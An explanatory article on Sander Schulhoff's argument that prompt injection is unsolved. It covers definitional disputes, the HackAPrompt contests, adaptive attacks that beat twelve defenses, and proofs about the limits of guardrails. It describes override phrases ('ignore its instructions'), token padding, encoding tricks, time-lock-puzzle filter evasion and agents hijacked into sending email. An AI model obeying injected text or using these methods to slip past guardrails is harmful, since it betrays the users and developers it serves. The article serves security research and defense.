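# Sander Schulhoff on prompt injection as an unsolved security problem

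## Schulhoff's work on prompting and his definition of prompt injection

Sander Schulhoff is an AI researcher and entrepreneur. He works on prompting, the practice of steering a language model with written instructions, and on prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied to an AI application makes the model stray from its assigned task. He argues that nobody can reliably fix this weakness inside the model. As he puts it in his essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, which he amended in February 2026, "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He also argues that the commercial filters sold to stop prompt injection do not work, and that safety has to come from limiting what an AI system can do.

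Schulhoff worked on prompting before he turned to security. He was a machine learning researcher at the University of Maryland and wrote Learn Prompting, an open-source guide that has reached more than three million people, according to the biography in Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*. The guide went online two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *AI prompt engineering in 2025*, and grew into a company that Schulhoff runs. He also organizes HackAPrompt, a series of public competitions to attack language models. He co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, lists him as its fellow on the paper. His companies sell courses and security testing, so he has a commercial stake in the market whose products he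 criticizes.

### The Prompt Report

His best-known academic work on prompting is *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey he wrote with Ilie and colleagues. The team searched three databases with 44 keywords and collected 4,247 distinct records. People labeled a sample of 1,661 papers, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. In a check against 100 human judgments, the GPT-4 filter missed a quarter of the papers it should have kept. The final set held 1,565 papers, from which the team drew 58 techniques for text prompts, in six categories, and 40 for other media.

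The survey concludes that prompt injection and related attacks "likely are impossible to solve entirely." The announcement of the first HackAPrompt had been more tentative ("perhaps no solution at all"), and by June 2025 Schulhoff was calling the problem unsolvable without qualification. The survey's chapter on alignment, meaning how well a model's output fits what its users need, collects evidence that prompts are fragile. On some tasks, changes as small as spacing or capitalization moved the model LLaMA 2 7B's score from near 0 to 0.804.

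A case study shows the same fragility, and the team concluded from it that language models "are being cajoled, not programmed." Schulhoff spent about 20 hours and 47 recorded steps on a prompt to detect entrapment, a sign of suicidal crisis, in posts from an online support forum. His best prompt scored an F1 of 0.53. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that show the sign (0.38 here), with recall, the share of posts showing the sign that the prompt flags (0.86); one sentence of the survey swaps the two figures. That prompt contained a colleague's email that he had accidentally pasted in twice, and removing the duplicate lowered the score to 0.45. DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts automatically, then reached 0.548. That score comes from a separate test set and the 0.53 from the posts Schulhoff used for development, so the two are not directly comparable, but DSPy also clearly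 beat his prompts on the test set.

Schulhoff has since used the catalogue to give advice. On Lenny's Podcast, in the episode *Sander Schulhoff* (June 2025), he recommended few-shot prompting, which means showing the model examples of the desired output, above every other technique. He cited a job for a medical coding startup, where GPT-4 got almost nothing right until he added worked examples with reasons. He thought this raised accuracy by 70%. (The newsletter's summary gives a rise from 0% to 90%, but he had given those figures for unnamed studies.) The newsletter also lists breaking a problem into parts, asking the model to criticize its own answer, and supplying more background. Schulhoff said that telling a model it is a math professor may once have improved accuracy but no longer does, though assigning a role still helps with style. According to the newsletter, threats do not work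 either.

The survey's measurements are now dated. Its main comparison of techniques used GPT-3.5, where examples with worked reasoning did best and asking for step-by-step thought without examples did worse than a plain question. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, still builds on the survey's 58 techniques and six categories. The catalogue is therefore still in use, but that doesn't show that the old scores apply to current models, and Schulhoff's reversal on role prompting is a reason to expect that some of the rankings won't hold.

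### How outside text reaches the model

A company that builds a product on a language model usually rents the model and writes a developer prompt, which engineers often call the system prompt. It contains the instructions the model receives before any user input. Schulhoff's stock example is a website that recommends books. The developer writes a prompt telling the model to recommend a book for the following person, and the visitor types a description. The website's software adds the description after the instruction and sends both to the model. If the visitor types an instruction instead of a description, it ends up in the same block of text as the developer's instruction.

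Nothing in the block marks the developer's words as binding. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, short fragments that each have a number. Simon Willison, the independent developer who coined the term "prompt injection," pointed out in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023) that this step turns instructions and input into one undifferentiated list of integers, which the model then continues with whatever fits statistically. He was responding to a course, made in partnership with OpenAI, that advised developers to enclose outside text in punctuation marks. He got around this defense by typing the same marks himself, and then found another attack that didn't need them.

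Chat systems now wrap each passage in role tags that mark whether the system, the user or the model wrote it. Injection is possible because the tags sit in the same sequence as everything else, though how often it succeeds is an empirical question. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which Willison summarized, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the style of a passage can sway a model more than its real source does. One open model overrode its safety training when a user's text imitated a model's private reasoning. Willison observed in June 2026 that the laboratories' training against injection does appear to make these attacks much harder to carry out.

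Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, by hand or with automated tools. Adversarial robustness is how well a model or system withstands deliberate attempts to trick it. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure can be far higher. A static evaluation tests a defense with a fixed list of existing attacks, usually written against other systems. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the defense behaves.

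One defense against prompt injection is a guardrail, a separate classifier, often a language model, that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs. Another is a prompt-based defense, which is extra wording in the developer prompt, such as an instruction to ignore malicious input. The possible effects of a successful attack depend heavily on whether the target is an agent, an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code.

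### Three ways to draw the line

Schulhoff distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the system under attack. On Lenny's Podcast, in the episode *Sander Schulhoff 2.0* (December 2025), he described jailbreaking as "just you and the model," as when somebody logs into ChatGPT and talks it into explaining how to build a bomb. Prompt injection also involves a developer prompt, which the attacker wants the model to ignore. The harm may be the same in both cases, and he conceded there are many gray areas.

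Schulhoff had earlier treated jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection. In a February 2024 post, *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, which survives in revised form as Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he explains that he had found no agreed definitions when he wrote up the first HackAPrompt. He changed his mind because of a discussion on X that involved Willison; Riley Goodside, who first publicized the attack in 2022; and Kai Greshake, who introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had also classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in January 2024, which Willison called a misclassification.

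Willison wrote in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, in March 2024, that an attack is prompt injection only if an application concatenates, or joins end to end, untrusted input with a trusted prompt from its developer. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

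Schulhoff says his definitions agree with Willison's, and for most purposes they do. But Willison defines prompt injection by how the text was put together and jailbreaking by what the attacker wants to defeat, so a single attack can be both. Schulhoff's terms are mutually exclusive because they depend on whether there is a developer prompt. He uses ChatGPT as his example of a bare model, yet Willison notes that its image generator relied on restrictions written into a prompt joined to the user's text. Tricking the generator past those restrictions is prompt injection by Willison's definition, and it should be by Schulhoff's too, since OpenAI acted as the developer in that case.

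Schulhoff is one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the paper distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections differently than he does, by whose intent the attack violates. Nasr and colleagues define a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor making the system depart from its user's intent. They add that jailbreaks usually aim at publicly harmful content, whereas injections harm particular people, for example by leaking their data or sending email in their name. Schulhoff's definition depends on the application developer, who has no place in this scheme unless "model designer" is read broadly enough to include one.

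### The definitions on three cases

On the podcast, Schulhoff illustrates prompt injection with an imaginary website that writes stories. The developer prompts the model to write a story based on the visitor's idea, but a malicious visitor tells it to produce bomb-making instructions instead.

The Remoteli.io bot belonged to a site that lists remote jobs, and it used GPT-3 to answer any Twitter post that mentioned remote work, Willison wrote. On September 15, 2022, users discovered that they could redirect it by telling it to ignore its instructions, Ars Technica reported in *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot* (2022). They had it take responsibility for the Challenger shuttle disaster and threaten the president, according to Gizmodo. They also got it to reveal its developer prompt, which The Decoder reproduced and which told it to respond with a positive attitude toward remote work. Schulhoff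 calls this the first public example of prompt injection. He must mean the first hijacking of a live product, since Willison had named the attack three days earlier.

The remaining case is an email assistant that reads a stranger's message and obeys an order hidden in it.

| Case | Schulhoff: is there a developer prompt? | Willison: did trusted and untrusted text join? | Nasr and colleagues: whose intent is violated? |
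|---|---|---|---|
| Story website | Prompt injection | Prompt injection, and also a jailbreak if it defeats the model's safety filters | Jailbreak |
| Remoteli.io bot | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Depends on who counts as the user |
| Email assistant | Prompt injection, indirect | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |

All three agree on the email assistant, though Schulhoff's podcast wording fits it poorly because he spoke of a malicious user, and here the user is the victim. The attacker mainly overrides the user's request, and the developer prompt is secondary. His essay covers this case with the standard term "indirect prompt injection", which means an attack that a third party places in material the AI reads, such as an email or a web page.

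The definitions classify the attack on the story website differently. The visitor is the user, so the attack doesn't thwart the user's intent, and the visitor extracts something the model's designer forbids. Under the rule in *The Attacker Moves Second*, that is a jailbreak. If the visitor only wanted free help with homework, neither the model's designer nor the user would object, so the attack would fit neither of that paper's categories, though Schulhoff and Willison would still call it prompt injection. The omission did little harm in a paper whose purpose was to test existing defenses, but it leaves the paper without a term for attacks that harm only the developer.

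Schulhoff's other example on the podcast is MathGPT, a site that had GPT-3 write code to solve a user's problem and then ran the code on the site's own server. One user attacked the developer by getting the model to write code that extracted the site's secret key for OpenAI's service, then reported the flaw responsibly.

Whether the Remoteli.io incident counts as prompt injection depends on who the bot's user was. If the people posting on Twitter were its users, then getting it to threaten the president was jailbreaking, and getting it to post harmless nonsense was neither jailbreaking nor prompt injection. If the user was the company, whose purposes the bot served, then the posters were outsiders and the whole episode was prompt injection.

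This matters to buyers of defenses because a product built for one attack can miss another. Willison warns about detectors that vendors sell against prompt injection but train on jailbreaks. Such a detector may catch a request for a napalm recipe but miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. The second request contains nothing objectionable, so a list of forbidden subjects would not catch it. It is an attack only because a stranger wrote it and the assistant has access to the mailbox.

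The attacker's position also determines which designs are available. The email assistant has an honest user, so its developer can trust the user's request and restrict what the assistant may do before it opens any mail. Prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, relies on the same assumption. It cannot protect the story website, where the request itself is the attack. A site that only writes stories also has no mailbox or database to lock down, and preventing the model from giving bomb instructions is up to the company that trained it. Schulhoff writes in his essay that only the laboratories can prevent their models from giving out harmful information. MathGPT needed a place to run code away from its secrets. Schulhoff's definition correctly groups the three cases by the mechanism they share, but it is little help in choosing between these remedies.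 *The Attacker Moves Second* offers a more useful question for that choice, which is whose intent is under attack, provided the developer is added to the list.

A case from August 2026 fits none of the three definitions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to unpack an archive and run a program that silently loaded a malicious file from it. Rehberger reported that the attack worked 80% of the time. Willison first classified it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would have found none. Rehberger advised running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to credentials or private files, which limits the damage from both this attack and ordinary prompt injection.

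## Testing defenses with crowds and with adaptive attacks

### The first HackAPrompt

Schulhoff's case against defenses began with a contest he ran in May and June 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries attacked ten small applications for a share of $37,500 in prizes. Each application was a developer prompt with a gap for the contestant's text. The usual goal was to make the model output exactly "I have been PWNED" (hacker slang for "beaten"), though in one application contestants had to extract a secret key instead. The organizers chose a harmless phrase so that software could judge every attempt and nobody had to produce dangerous text. They argued that someone who can dictate a model's exact words could also dictate a harmful command in a system connected to tools.

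The levels grew harder, starting with a developer prompt that only asked for a translation into Spanish. The second prompt also warned the model about adversarial input. Level five used a sandwich defense, which repeats the instruction after the untrusted text, and level eight placed the input under a long policy with examples of refusals. Some levels also used ordinary software to check or change the input. Level seven rejected a list of words, and level nine banned the letters of "pwned" and put a backslash before every character. Contestants solved nine levels within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

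Contestants could choose among three models, all now outdated: GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google. They tried 560,161 prompts in a practice interface, and 7.7% of those worked. Of the 41,596 prompts they submitted for scoring, 83.2% worked, since people mostly submitted prompts that had already succeeded. The success rate per practice prompt was about 8% for FlanT5-XXL and 7% for the other two. (The paper's table lists these figures under submissions, but its totals match the practice set.) These rates can't be used to rank the models, because double points for ChatGPT and a separate prize for FlanT5-XXL influenced people's choices.

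The team compiled a taxonomy of 29 techniques from the contest and earlier papers. Some are simple, such as giving a bare instruction or telling the model to ignore earlier ones. Others disguise forbidden words through encoding or translation, or hide the malicious request inside an innocent-looking task. GPT-4 sorted 1,000 contest prompts into these categories, and its labels matched the team's about 75% of the time. Simple and compound instructions appeared in almost every prompt, but the paper's text and a figure caption give different techniques as the next most common.

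Contestants developed one new technique, which was to pad their prompts with thousands of tokens so that ChatGPT had room left only for the target phrase. They needed it because the contest accepted only output that matched the phrase exactly. An attacker who wants an email sent has less reason to care whether the model generates more text afterwards.

Schulhoff and colleagues list several limits. They tested few models, most of them through closed services that change without notice, and at least 6,000 of the prompts work only some of the time. Getting a model to repeat a fixed phrase is also easier to define than getting it to reveal particular private information. Every attack was direct, so the contest doesn't cover indirect prompt injection, the kind that threatens an email assistant. The contest also had no undefended versions of the same tasks, so it showed that people could beat nine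 of the ten setups but didn't measure how much any defense had helped.

### HackAPrompt 2.0 and the reuse of the data

Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025) promised five tracks and $100,000 in prizes, and described three of the tracks: familiar harms such as misinformation, attacks on agents, and speculative future attacks. The contest opened with two tracks instead, according to Yanni's *NEW*, a newsletter from Learn Prompting's chief operating officer. One, on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, offered $50,000, and the other, "Agents and More," offered $60,000. OpenAI sponsored the contest. Learn Prompting later advertised $500,000 in prizes, but HackAPrompt's home page lists over $100,000 given away and more than 30,000 competitors.

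The public data from the new contests is much smaller. HackAPrompt's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists 602,000 rows of prompts from 2023 and 16,900 rows from a 2025 track named after Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. Other organizers have also run larger contests than the first HackAPrompt. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs a rival contest platform, reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, of which about 62,000 succeeded.

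StruQ's developers, who train a model to keep instructions apart from data, included the 2023 prompts in their tests. In December 2025, researchers used them in another paper to train classifiers that detect attacks, as Schulhoff and colleagues had suggested in their security recommendations. Schulhoff said in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* that every frontier laboratory and most Fortune 500 companies use the paper and the dataset. According to the episode's official page, companies use the data to benchmark their security.

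That last use is the static evaluation Schulhoff condemns in his essay, where he objects that vendors make guardrails look better than they are by scoring them on prompts designed to attack other models. His own dataset consists of such prompts, and his team had early evidence of how quickly they stop working. When the team reran prompts that had beaten ChatGPT on a slightly later version, the prompts transferred poorly, which the team attributed largely to OpenAI's updates. A defense that fails against these prompts is certainly weak, but one that passes may only have faced attacks that no longer work on anything. The practice is still widespread. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, from the security vendor HiddenLayer, describes downloading public datasets and measuring detection rates as a typical way to assess a product.

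The objection applies if developers train a classifier on the data and then score it on other prompts from the same contest, because those prompts resemble the ones it learned from. It doesn't apply directly to the training itself, which is not an evaluation. StruQ later failed a harder test.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues ran that test in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which they released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They tested 12 defenses in four families, following the rule in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works and has ample computing power.

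- The prompt-based defenses were prompt sandwiching, Spotlighting (which uses special markers to set trusted text apart) and RPO (which searches automatically for protective wording).
- Training defenses adjust the model on examples of attacks. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- The guardrails were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

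Three of the four kinds of attack are automated, and people carry out the fourth. In each automated attack, a program proposes attack texts, scores the results, and uses the most promising ones to write new texts. The gradient attack calculates from the model's internals which tokens to change. The team found such methods unreliable and used one only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model with no safety training makes five attempts per session over 32 sessions for each example, and its weights are updated based on the scores. The attacker model also receives the methods section of the paper that describes the defense. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight variations at a time and another model grades them from 1 to 10, up to a limit of 800 queries.

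Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace and travel tasks where the injected instruction is in material the agent reads. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The static attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The results in the first two columns of figures are from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

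| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% (2% by its makers' report) | 96% | – |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

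The defenses did as badly in the other tests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, reinforcement learning attacks beat RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%. They also beat StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, they redirected the model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about what the team would expect from an undefended model. Keeping MELON's design secret gave it little protection. The search attack reached a 95% success rate with Llama 3.3 70B once the attacking model had information about how MELON worked.

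The results on GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence against static evaluation. With no defense, the static template failed every time, so any defense added to the model would have earned a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Its success rates on GPT-5 Mini were also lower than the paper's headline figure of above 90% for most defenses. Spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%, and Model Armor cut it to 56%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this.

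PIGuard did best among the guardrails, but it also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent's score for completing them fell from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely changed the score but stopped almost no attacks.

The 12 defenses tested try either to make a model resist an attack or to detect the attack. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded against these in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks.

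Newer models resist better, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark of 21 scenarios by Jain, Hartmann and Li, had one language model attack another and revise its approach after each reply. The attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. These rates are far below those of 2025, but 15 rounds is a much smaller budget than 800 queries, and the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved.

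### Schulhoff and the sandwich

Nasr and colleagues cite Schulhoff's Learn Prompting guide as their source for prompt sandwiching. In *Sandwich Defense*, a page in the guide's catalogue of defensive measures, Schulhoff credits the technique to Altryne, the online name of Alex Volkov, whom the HackAPrompt paper also thanks. In the October 2024 version of the page, he writes that the sandwich "should be more secure" than placing the instruction only after the user's text, but warns that one known type of attack defeats it.

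Contestants had beaten the sandwich defense on level five long before then, and his team had concluded in 2023 that prompt-based defenses "do not work." He called them "fundamentally flawed" in Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024), less than six weeks after that version of the page. In the essay they are "the worst of the worst." Both the catalogue and the essay can be right, because the catalogue compares weak defenses with each other and the essay is about whether any of them provides security. But a developer who read only the catalogue page could have thought the sandwich defense was a sensible precaution.

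It does defend against crude attacks. It lowered the static template's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 21%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. It made hardly any difference against the search. But Schulhoff overstates the case when he writes that the first HackAPrompt found such defenses "did not work at all." The contest had no undefended tasks for comparison, so it could not have shown that. Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini is evidence that such defenses can work to some degree, though few developers would want to rely on one that fails in nearly half of the scenarios.

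### People against machines

Schulhoff and his colleague Michael Ilie organized the human part of *The Attacker Moves Second* as a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote the untrusted text that an AgentDojo agent would read, then watched its reasoning and tool calls. The organizers disguised the models' names and didn't reveal whether a defense was running. Contestants beat every challenge, and produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

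For each defense, the organizers ran the same scenario with and without it, which the 2023 contest had not done. The results were erratic. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4%. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, roughly halved the rate for Grok 4, from 14.3% to 7.8%, but more than doubled it for Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, from 5.3% to 12.0%. Sandwiching is unlikely to help attackers that much. More probably, different people attacked the two versions, or attackers reused on one version what had worked on the other.

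People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search in 69%. But Nasr and colleagues counted a human success if any participant managed it, and each scenario drew a crowd (usually fewer than 500 people), while the search ran only once per scenario. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 people with a 1% chance each, that is 95%. Real contestants are neither equally skilled nor independent, but a crowd can still have a near-perfect success rate when almost everyone in it fails. The team acknowledges this problem and expects that the search would do much better with repeated runs because its results vary so much.

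The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individual people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a public product, since anybody can attack it and one success may be enough, but that figure doesn't show that a skilled person is a better attacker than a program.

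Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast that people need 10 to 30 attempts to break a defense, according to the account of the episode in *Sander Schulhoff on AI Security and Guardrails*. That figure isn't in the paper or its appendices, according to which the best participant used as few as 50 queries. As a rough check, 10 to 30 attempts per success would mean a success rate of about 3 to 10% per submission. Of the 30 combinations of a model and a defense listed in the appendices, 7 had success rates above that range and 16 had rates below it. Every combination with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini took more than 40 submissions per success.

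These averages include beginners and winners who kept resubmitting to shorten their prompts, so an expert would need fewer attempts. They also count an attack only if the agent finished the user's task too, which is stricter than the main text's rule and may explain why three combinations show 0.0% although participants beat every challenge. Schulhoff's range may therefore be fair for skilled people facing the weaker models. The closest match to his range in the paper is the automated search, which needed a median of 13 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro when it succeeded.

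By 2026 the human lead was in doubt. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who co-founded Gray Swan, told Latent Space that specialized red-teaming models can now beat people at breaking AI systems. According to Web Directions' summary of the interview, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, they drew examples from their company's own contests. Pooling also helps machines. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone. NIST, the US standards institute, still regards contests with human attackers as a key way to measure how well defenses hold up, and has helped analyze one in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in automated red teaming, but its founders' claim is plausible. The best person in the 2025 comparison beat a single run of the search by only about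 two scenarios, and that search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since far surpassed.

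## Why he says the problem cannot be patched and guardrails fail

Schulhoff expects the next defense to break too, although twelve broken defenses don't prove that it will. He gives his reasons in his essay and in the December 2025 podcast episode. They rest on five premises, some much stronger than others, though he doesn't number them himself.

### 1. The number of possible attacks is practically infinite

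Any prompt could be an attack, so Schulhoff counts the possible prompts. For GPT-5 he puts the number at 1 followed by a million zeros. He doesn't derive the figure, but it is easy to reproduce. If a model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and accepts a prompt of about 190,000 tokens, there are 200,000^190,000 full-length prompts, because each position can hold any token. That is roughly 10 to the power of one million, since the base-10 logarithm of 200,000 is about 5.3 and 190,000 × 5.3 is about 1,007,000.

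He adds that nobody could test them all within the age of the universe, even at 1,000 prompts a second. That is true even of four-token prompts, since testing every one at that rate would take nearly four times the age of the universe.

However, the huge number of possible prompts does not by itself prove that guardrails fail. It also matters how easily an attacker can find a prompt that works. An encryption key may have 2^256 possible values, and that number protects the defender because only one value works and a near miss gives the attacker no hint. Schulhoff's experiments provide good evidence on how easily attackers can find working prompts. When the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat a defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only a few dozen queries.

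The count does rule out defenses that work from a list. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. A defense therefore has to recognize something attacks have in common, or impose limits that hold whatever the prompt contains.

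### 2. A vendor's "99%" is meaningless

Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast that most guardrail vendors claim to catch 99% of attacks. He objected that they test too few attacks for the figure to be "statistically significant," given how many are possible. This is a mistake, because the sampling error of a percentage depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. If a guardrail catches 990 of 1,000 attacks drawn at random, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, whether there are a million possible attacks or 10 to the power of a million.

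Schulhoff's objection to static evaluation is the sound one. Attackers do not limit themselves to the attacks on a test list, so the 99% may be a precise estimate for the wrong set of attacks. AI laboratories sometimes test this way too. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only with attacks the company already knew.

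Even a guardrail that performed as advertised would offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, half the failure rate that vendors advertise. The chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100) and about 92% after 500.

Repeated attacks are not fully independent in practice. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded in 38% and more than 99% of cases. The rates were probably lower because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others, so more attempts at a hard one add little. Assuming independence can also underestimate the risk, since an attacker who learns from failures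 has a better chance on later attempts.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on where it runs. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that in a graphical interface attackers had broken through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

All of this assumes that the attacker can keep trying. A reader of the essay pointed out that social engineering also has endless variations, yet a person grows suspicious after about three failed attempts. The reader wondered whether AI could do something similar. David C recommends a similar approach, which is to log failed tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so the logs may help a company catch them early. This won't help against someone who practices on the same model through a private account.

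### 3. "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain"

Schulhoff says that after patching ordinary software you can be 99.99% sure the bug is gone, but after trying to patch a model you can be 99.99% sure it is still there. He didn't measure these numbers, but the contrast is real. The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterized query, which passes a user's text to the database separately from the command. As David C explains, the database then cannot interpret that text as an instruction. This protects against every attack of that type, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

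Retraining gives no such guarantee. It makes a model less likely to obey the attacks it was trained on and similar ones, but it may not help against different attacks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent, and that model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had discovered and released it to all users. The company calls this patching but concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

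Schulhoff argues that the problem cannot be patched because attackers have broken existing defenses and the best researchers at the richest laboratories haven't solved it. This is good evidence about known methods, but it doesn't rule out a new one that works. Researchers have since tried to prove the claim in several papers.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) comes closest to the slogan. It proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way, with no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts: the model cannot reliably recover where a passage came from, untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does, and finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways to express the same request. The proof does not apply to models with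 an enforced separation, and the paper recommends research on building them.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged, the wrapper cannot make every output safe, because some prompt on the border between safe and unsafe must also pass unchanged. The result doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, as many guardrails do.

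*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) starts with the case of an agent that receives a claim it cannot check. Suppose an email states that a manager has approved a payment. If the agent cannot verify this, an honest email and a fraudulent one look identical, so any rule for responding will be wrong in one of the two cases. The paper doesn't prove that such pairs always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify, and it adds that defenses are not futile.

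These results rule out perfection, but they don't set a minimum failure rate that matters in practice. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with all of them. The results support Schulhoff's claim that nobody can eliminate the problem inside today's models, but not his implication that reducing it is pointless.

The NCSC and OpenAI take roughly this middle position. The NCSC's David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He calls language models inherently confusable deputies, after an older type of flaw in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its privileges. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved,'" but expects to keep reducing the risk.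 In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organization OWASP, still called it unresolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

A guarantee is possible outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that injected instructions cannot cause harmful leaks if the system permanently withdraws the vulnerable tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The proof has conditions, such as not covering tools whose reply depends on the particular call, and the model remains as easy to trick as before.

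### 4. Guardrails neither stop nor deter attackers

Schulhoff's evidence that guardrails don't stop attackers is strong, since adaptive attacks beat all four in *The Attacker Moves Second*. There is also a theoretical reason to expect guardrails to fail. Companies want a guardrail to use much less computation than the model it protects, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows how an attacker could exploit the difference. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but slow to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster cannot tell that the instruction is there. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist. It shows that for any fast input filter, some model and some attack will defeat it, but it does not show that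 a given product fails against the attacks it meets.

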